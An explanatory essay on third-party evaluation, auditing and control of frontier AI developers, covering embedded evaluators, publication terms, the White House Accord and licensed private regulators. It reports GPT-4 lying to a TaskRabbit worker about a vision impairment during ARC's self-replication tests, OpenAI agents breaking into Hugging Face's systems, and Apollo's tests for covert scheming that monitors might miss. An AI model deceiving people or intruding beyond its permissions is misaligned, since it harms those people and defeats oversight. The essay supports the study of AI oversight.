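# Third-Party Oversight and Security for AI Systems

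## What outside parties do for AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI systems depend on other organisations to test, defend and run them. Non-profits test new models for dangerous abilities before release, security firms look for ways around the safeguards, and cloud companies supply the computers. Their most important customers are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a field with few settled rules. A developer that shares non-public information with outsiders usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it has a large say over when the testing happens, what it covers and what anyone may publish.

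### First, second and third parties

The terms "first party", "second party" and "third party" come from the inspection and certification of goods. A first party checks its own product, as a developer does when its staff test a new model. A second party checks something it is buying, such as a police force testing a facial-recognition system for bias before signing the contract. A third party checks a product but takes no part in the sale.

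In AI, a third party is a body that performs a function for or on a system and is neither the system's developer nor part of the state. The term therefore excludes regulators. It also excludes government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although their staff do much the same work as private evaluators. Brundage and colleagues credit these two bodies with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

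Other writers draw the boundary differently, and they disagree mainly about how to classify an auditor the developer hires. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) follow the convention that a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to carry out an audit. Their examples include Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook hired to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would class this non-profit as a second party because it had a contract with the company it examined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors the audited organisation did not hire, including regulators and journalists. *AI auditing* (2024) classes every auditor with a contract as internal.

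When a developer announces that a third party has examined its model, readers therefore still need to find out who picked the examiner, who paid, what the examiner saw, and who could stop it from publishing. Because the labels are unclear, Raji and colleagues look at the details of each arrangement instead. The broad definition above includes hired bodies but does not presume that they are independent.

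### Oversight, security and infrastructure

Third parties perform three functions for AI developers. One is oversight, which means finding out what a system or its developer does and judging it. The most common form is evaluation, which tests what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. In 2025, for example, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measured how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete. An evaluator may visit a company for a few weeks or work inside it with continuing access, as an embedded evaluator. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, often using evidence that the public cannot see. An incident investigation traces a failure to its causes, as the US National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency, has done for crashes of self-driving cars.

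Much of what is called auditing in AI is evaluation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine AI systems as wholes, set three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and attention to the risks of the whole system. The review's selection criteria largely ensured that the third condition was met, but the other two were mostly missing. Over half of the documents specified no auditor, whereas an auditor under US aviation certification must first complete training in the industry's quality-management standard. The comparison is a little harsh on a young field, since about two-thirds of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals that nobody had yet carried out.

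Some outside help is not oversight, even when the helper examines the model closely. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, distinguishes between assessments that confirm a developer's own tests or challenge them with different methods and those that add expertise or staff the developer lacks. A biologist who designs a test for the developer's internal use is in effect temporary staff. The Forum also insists that outside assessment complements a developer's internal processes and does not replace them. One would expect developers to hold roughly this view, but few evaluators would dispute it.

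Contractors provide security by testing defences, running the closed environments in which models attempt dangerous tasks, and guarding both the sites and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how organisations specialising in cybersecurity and biosafety tested the company's models with and without safety mitigations. Tests with the mitigations on show how well the defences hold, and tests without them show what an attacker would gain by defeating them. Together, these tests serve both oversight and security, and one firm can easily sell both services.

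Infrastructure providers supply the chips, cloud computing or data centres on which developers train and run their systems. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This category also includes hosting and customer identity checks. Companies with no stake in AI sometimes end up making these checks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that an outside tester connected the model to chemistry tools, had it find purchasable compounds similar to a leukaemia drug, and tried to order one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address instead of a residential one, but the compound still arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not establish whether the supplier had recognised a university researcher or made a mistake.

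### Five steps of power

Two bodies can perform the same function with very different powers over the developer. Those powers form a ladder.

| Step | What the body can do | What happens if the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give the developer its opinion | The developer may ignore it |
| Publish | Put its findings before the public | The developer can reply, but cannot keep the findings quiet |
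| Certify | Attest that a system or company meets a standard | The developer goes without the certificate and loses any customer who insists on one |
| Block | Stop a release, a sale or a supply of computing | The developer cannot go ahead |
| Compel | Order the developer to act, for example to hand over records or withdraw a model | The developer must obey or face a penalty |

At the lowest level of oversight, outside assessors can only advise the developer. OpenAI used this kind of oversight for the release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone may download. The concern was that a malicious user could train the model further until it became dangerous in biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI tested this itself, because few outsiders have the equipment, and invited assessors to review the method over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations,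 rejected others, and published its reasons for rejecting them.

Publication puts more pressure on a developer if the outside body can publish without permission. Critics without access to a system's inner workings usually can. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes how these critics expose flaws in systems already in use, which the company must then repair or face public scrutiny. Evaluators with privileged access are often less free to publish. METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive scheming) and the security company Irregular have published assessments of OpenAI models, but OpenAI first reviewed each assessment for confidentiality and accuracy.

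The effect of certification depends on how others treat it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the European Union's Notified Bodies as external auditors. These are organisations that member states designate to assess products against EU law. Where the law forbids the sale of a product without their certificate, a refusal to certify also blocks the product. A cloud company can also block a product by declining to serve a customer. Mostly courts and regulators have the power to compel, and a private body has it only as far as a statute or contract provides.

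An outside body can have different levels of power over different tasks. A cloud company may be able to block a customer who refuses to prove their identity, but only advise the same customer on safety tests. METR could only advise on GPT-4 in 2023, but in 2025 it published a report on GPT-5 with OpenAI's approval. Calling an organisation an overseer of AI is therefore informative only if the description also states the task and the organisation's level of power over it.

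### Where the power comes from

A third party may get its power from a contract with the developer, a state licence or statute, control of something the developer needs, or professional standing.

In frontier AI, an outside assessor's power usually comes from a contract, and the excerpts OpenAI has released show how narrow that power can be. The outputs of any unreleased model, anything the assessor (called "Supplier") creates by using one, and the terms of the agreement are all confidential. The assessor may use its work for research and academic publication only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and states that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline the money. These terms give an assessor access that other outsiders don't have, but the developer decides how much.

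A law can require companies to undergo audits. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for the largest online platforms. The platforms still hire the auditors, so *AI auditing* classifies them as internal. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises the accountants of listed companies in the United States. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval.

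An outside party that controls something a developer needs can constrain the developer without anyone granting it authority. A company that owns the data centre can switch off the machines, and few suppliers offer computing on the scale that frontier models require. Insurers have a weaker form of this power when a developer cannot win customers or raise money without insurance.

Professional standing is the weakest source of authority on paper, but it has changed what governments do. Raji and colleagues recall that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial-recognition products for years without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups. After an outside audit, the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades, the institute measured the differences and found that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American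 people than white men. Bodies that rely on standing alone have more freedom but less access. *AI auditing* observes that auditors without a formal tie to their target typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation.

### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy is the right to perform a function and to have one's decisions respected, and a body can perform a function well without having that right. Accountability concerns what happens after a body acts. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional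 association or a journalist.

He insists on the last element because, without possible consequences, the actor is only supplying information. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act. A veto also counts as a consequence. Transparency alone is not accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without having to answer questions from anyone in particular. Some forms of control are not accountability either. An order given in advance directs conduct without requiring anyone to justify it, whereas accountability mainly concerns what an actor has already done.

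An outside party can be accountable for a decision without having the legitimate authority to make it. Suppose a cloud company decides that a customer's model is too dangerous and cuts off the servers, and the customer sues for breach of contract. The company is accountable because it must explain itself to a court, answer questions, and pay damages if it loses. But even if it wins on the wording of the contract, none of this establishes that a seller of computing had any right to decide which models the public may use.

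Bovens's accountability relation also applies twice to third-party oversight, since the developer may answer to the evaluator and the evaluator ought to answer to somebody too. Bovens says the obligation to explain can be self-imposed, as in voluntary audits, so an evaluator invited by the developer can still hold it to account if the evaluator is able to judge the developer and its judgement may have consequences.

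### ARC Evals and GPT-4

In the best-known early case, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The center was a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, was developing methods to give early warning of dangerous models. To test whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help, the team placed it in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The team wanted to know whether such a program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, set up copies and make itself harder to shut down.

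The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

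ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. The finding was preliminary, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* explains why. ARC lacked two things it needed for a reliable judgement: the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and access to the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

Many people nevertheless thought the episode was an audit. On 30 May 2024 Beth Barnes, the head of the team, which had by then become METR, posted a correction saying that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's model Claude, and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. The work consisted of research collaborations and "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the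 companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a decision to release. This work counts as advice on the ladder, and METR was not yet a forum in Bovens's terms, because its judgement could have consequences only if the developer chose to publish it or act on it.

METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access, but said in the same post that it did not have them. Whether it would expand into that role depended partly on whether companies would grant the access, and whether governments would require it or prefer to do the work themselves. The question of which functions a third party may perform, and on what conditions, also applies to other evaluators, the contractors who guard model weights, and the companies that own the data centres.

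## The case for evaluators invited in by developers

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would do the same. No law required either company to do this. Both have since signed agreements with evaluators, though OpenAI's terms fall well short of Anthropic's.

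### Why a developer would open its doors

Evaluators invited in by a developer can see information that the public cannot. A developer watches its models through training and knows how its safeguards work, while everyone else knows only what it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some unpublished details would help malicious actors and that others, such as information about training and computing power, are commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to show this material to a few outsiders, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

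Earlier forms of testing gave evaluators much less access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the finished model and a "railfree" version remotely, read the model's unedited reasoning, and see OpenAI's updated answers to parts of a questionnaire. An evaluator with that access can test what a model does, but learns little about how the company trained it or why managers thought it was ready. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow release decisions, and talk to employees. This access lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

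The developers also argue that an invitation gets evaluators in faster than legislation would. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a field with no agreed standards or legislation for independent reviews, so an evaluator who waits for a legal right of entry remains without access. Six METR staff had desks and computers at Anthropic by 15 October, less than five weeks after Amodei's essay.

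Perhaps the best reason speed matters is that nobody yet knows what a good rule on access would look like. Anthropic points out that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and OpenAI says the same of its own programme. A legislature that wrote the rules today would have to guess, whereas companies and evaluators can try several arrangements and find out which ones work, and a later law could adopt those. Anthropic adds that it remains responsible for safety and that the evaluators make that responsibility "more verifiable".

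### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision. According to the French technology site Clubic, the company argues that a large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators station examiners on its premises to catch dangerous risk-taking before it threatens the public. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

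The comparison with bank examiners supports the need for access, but not granting it by invitation. A bank examiner works for a public authority and has a legal right to enter. The bank does not choose the examiner or negotiate what is examined, and the authority can order the bank to change its conduct. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and can publish criticism but cannot order changes.

The arrangement is also smaller in scale than bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Employee-level access also means a lot of reading, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results.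 Krell expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up, and to leave some things unread. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, was more enthusiastic and hoped that all frontier developers would copy it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic, each with different permissions. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. When SecureBio finishes, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights.

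In the middle tier, an evaluator receives more information and may publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly. Reports of the announcement list no one in this tier. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access, and METR is the only one so far. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has begun talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New partners have less access and less freedom to publish until Anthropic has seen that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work.

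SecureBio can therefore only advise, whereas METR can publish. Nobody in any tier can stop a release or withhold a certificate that Anthropic needs.

METR's six staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Infobae, an Argentine news site, quotes the company as saying that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Three categories are off limits:

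- customer data;
- information protected by legal privilege;
- the architecture of the models.

Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share it, after an internal review, when the stakes justify doing so. METR's team must not share what it learns with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

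METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Without these comments, readers of a redacted report could not tell whether the missing information was a trade secret or merely embarrassing.

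The companies and evaluators bargained hard over these terms. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that the reported demand for control did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions.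 With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

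METR told its readers this at the top of the post and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The right to comment therefore worked, although METR noted that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed. Readers know that much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they still cannot check the conclusions against it. A developer that gives up its veto over an evaluator's conclusions can still make them much less persuasive by redacting the evidence.

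### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor receives the access that it and OpenAI agree its task requires.

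Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly act against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would notice. The newsletter thezvi, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will test:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
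2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

For the initial stage, Apollo gets selected models (both released and unreleased), checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes made during training, and behaviour flagged by the monitoring systems. It also gets the computing power to run its own experiments. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

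Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the finding, subject to redaction. If it finds no record, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not repeat what the engineer said.

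This rule has some merit because an offhand remark can be mistaken or out of date. But it works well only if the records are good and the evaluator has access to them. Employees are most useful to an evaluator when they know something the records do not show, and in those cases OpenAI decides whether the information can appear.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest to date using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, using samples of the checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and testing, and the monitoring logs. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.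 A second, broader assessment of the monitoring systems depends on further agreement about its scope. The published accounts of the agreement give neither the length of METR's work nor any publication terms specific to it.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's training. It receives selected models, the tests and their results, supporting data, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect release decisions.

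Goodfire's role is different because it will mostly add to OpenAI's own capacity, like the biologist who designs a developer's internal test. It will place researchers at OpenAI to study the internal workings of models, monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to models and systems but does not define the phrase, and accounts of its agreement give no end date. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz likes the choice of all four organisations but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

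| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce; none reported for METR or Goodfire |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | An agreed task for each assessor |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data and records |
| Withheld | Customer data, privileged legal information, model architecture | Slack messages; for Apollo, also material withheld for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
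| Talking to staff | Employees may share as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved employees; management must join the loop for others |
| Reporting what staff say | No attestation rule reported | For Apollo, only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports from Apollo; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models; some findings from Goodfire |
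| Redaction | Narrow categories in October's terms; any non-public information in November's assessment | For Apollo, confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | Allowed | Allowed for Apollo |

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic pledged to have independent, embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman promised to match it. OpenAI has partly kept that promise. Apollo and Goodfire will have people working inside the company, and all four assessors will see things that outsiders normally do not.

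However, evaluators have less access than employees do. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a list of approved employees with whom evaluators may have substantive conversations. To speak to anyone else, evaluators must first involve OpenAI's management. They also have no access to Slack, the messaging service staff use to talk informally. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, argued that unrestricted interviews show evaluators what they are missing. Evaluators can request a document only if they have some idea that it exists, and they often find out through casual conversation.

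Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so its tone calls for some caution, but Apollo's own announcement confirms that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information. Mowshowitz's criticism seems more serious. None of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and he considers checking this the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Anthropic had named the same job in September.

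OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. The lack of standards explains why a pilot might start small, but not why OpenAI's terms fall short of the pledge. Altman made the pledge when there were no standards either, and Anthropic had granted wider access a month before OpenAI announced its terms.

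### The dismissed researchers

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had recently worked on the problem at OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six in total. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the resulting report. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration.

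All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the auditors were negotiating when Altman had already committed the company to continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, a former employee who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, objected that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks. Raila's reply, about standards and deeper relationships, addressed the programme's terms but not the dismissals.

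The former employees have a grievance, and the public evidence does not show whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them, but their description of the terms matches what OpenAI and Apollo announced. Mowshowitz's worry about the dismissals applies whether or not they were justified. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over sharing information with outsiders may say less to the next outsider, even if they are on the approved list.

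### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented its agreements as support for a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this document on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a single page of voluntary promises, which the president called "self-policing". The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has four layers:

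1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and outside assessors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

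The board committee gives outside evaluators a named body inside the company that is supposed to receive their findings and act on them, which they have often lacked. But the Accord leaves the choice of evaluator to each company and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. It also commits companies to much less than Amodei and Altman promised, since an outside auditor can assess a company's controls without having the access an employee has.

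The Accord initially had no timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that government officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review its compliance. This order is odd because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would audit against.

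The signatories began with different amounts of experience with outside evaluation. Anthropic is working with or has agreements with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and cites the Accord and Amodei's pledge among its reasons. OpenAI has its four assessors. Google and Meta had some experience before the Accord because both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also publicly welcomed the Accord as a significant step. Nvidia and SpaceX signed in September and sent representatives to the December meeting. The White House's list for that meeting has SpaceX in place of xAI.

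### What a contract gives, a contract can take away

One objection is that invited evaluators remain subject to the developer's terms. A developer can narrow the scope of the next agreement, or let a four-month agreement expire without breaching it. Experts told Reuters that, without standards and legislation, companies could dictate how outsiders examine them and leave evaluators at their mercy.

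Even a government tester is in a weak position if it depends on an invitation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards to get help with a cyberattack). The institute could not verify this, and the public had only OpenAI's statement to rely on.

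Defenders of inviting evaluators can reply that a public promise is hard to back out of. Amodei and Altman made their pledges by name, in front of competitors, employees and governments. If a company then offers less, everyone can see the difference, and it may lose the trust of customers, staff and legislators. The timing made this risk worse for OpenAI, because California's attorney general sued it the same week it announced its assessors, alleging a pattern of incidents in which it had lost control of its systems. Anthropic's shift in October is also consistent with this argument. It dropped its demand for strict editorial control within weeks of Amodei's promise to do without it, though nobody outside the talks can say how much the promise contributed.

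Public promises make it more damaging for a developer to back out, but OpenAI's conduct suggests that a developer with valuable secrets may do so anyway. Altman's pledge was as public as Amodei's, yet OpenAI offered only restricted access and kept its terms despite the predictable criticism.

How much a developer loses by restricting an evaluator also depends on whether outsiders find out. METR was able to tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI refuses an attestation. If a developer dropped such a clause from its next contract, later restrictions would be much harder to see. The right to disclose limits on access and publication therefore probably protects an invited evaluator more than any particular grant of access does. METR asked developers for such transparency in October. The Accord's signatories wrote that "it may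 make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

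## The case for private verifiers licensed by the state

A statute could guarantee evaluators the access that developers now grant by contract, but there are no settled standards to write into it. To address this, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that the government decide how safe AI must be, and that licensed private companies compete to work out how to achieve this.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark first proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), when OpenAI's latest language model was GPT-2, and have since revised it. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

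### How a regulatory market works

The proposal responds to two weaknesses in current regulation. The first is that legislatures and agencies are slow to turn goals such as fairness or safety into technical requirements. The second is that governments have therefore left much of the detail to private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees consist mostly of industry engineers. Engineers could set safety standards for steam boilers without much public debate because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what it means for a hiring system to treat racial groups fairly, and nobody elected the engineers to decide. The public can't easily read the standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

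A regulatory market would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome for some use of AI. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several of them.
3. The government requires every company in the field to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Companies can choose their regulator and switch to another.
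4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients and monitors them. It may write rules, or build software that samples a bank's transactions or watches a car's data for signs of danger.
5. The government measures the results. If a regulator's clients miss the outcome, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The licence sets the results that every regulator must achieve, so regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency. They would also have much more power than METR has at Anthropic. Their contracts and the government's authorisation would let them impose requirements on clients and collect fines, which puts them at the top of the ladder of powers, among the bodies that can compel compliance.

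Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to the danger that someone could use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts decides who gets a licence. At first they apply the general principle that a company's work must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks would not make a model more useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins. As they see more tests, they add detailed requirements or numerical thresholds. Non-profits that now do this work could raise money and compete for contracts, or become businesses.

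Public authority rests with officials who answer to voters, because they set the outcomes and can revoke licences. The market is supposed to provide speed and skill. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire enough leading engineers, and think those they did hire would have little incentive to invent new tools. A private regulator that found a cheaper way to monitor a model could use it to win clients, so investors would have a reason to fund the research. Engineers who had built AI systems could also leave their employers and use their knowledge to start private regulators.

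A private regulator could also work in several countries without a treaty between them. Suppose some regulators of facial recognition audit the training data, others run statistical tests on the finished system, and one convenes juries to decide whether the system treats people fairly. Canada licenses all of them, Japan rejects the juries, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the data audits. A company that hires a data auditor can sell in Canada and Japan, and one that hires a statistical tester can sell in all three countries. Each country still sets its own targets, but a company that hires the statistical tester deals with one regulator instead of three.

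### Fathom's optional version

Fathom, an American non-profit that takes no money from AI developers, has worked on a similar model for two years. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market of licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), which check whether AI systems meet safety outcomes set by the government. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, an IVO only verifies that a developer meets a standard and does not write or enforce its own rules.

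Fathom also lets developers choose whether to take part. Developers that pass verification earn a signal that customers can trust and what Fathom calls "legal clarity". That clarity could be valuable because a court may have to decide whether a developer whose model injured someone took reasonable care, and there is little precedent on what that means for a frontier model. A legislature could give verified developers immunity from such claims, tell courts to presume they took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise, or merely allow the verification as evidence. Immunity would help developers most but make it hardest for injured people to recover damages, while allowing the evidence would change little for either.

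An optional scheme is easier to pass into law, and no developer has to stop work while the first verifiers establish themselves. Its main weakness is that careless developers have the least reason to volunteer. A larger legal reward for passing would bring more of them in, but it would also do more harm if the verifiers turned out to be lenient, since injured people would lose cases they should have won. A legislature therefore needs to know how reliable the verifiers are before it can decide how large the reward should be, but it won't have that information when the scheme starts.

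### An imagined developer

Suppose a country adopts Fathom's optional model, presumes that verified developers took reasonable care, and borrows its procedures from the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. Calder, a new testing company, applies for a licence with a plan that lists its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will keep its methods up to date, and how it will get clients to correct faults. Officials approve the plan once they are satisfied that Calder is independent of the AI industry.

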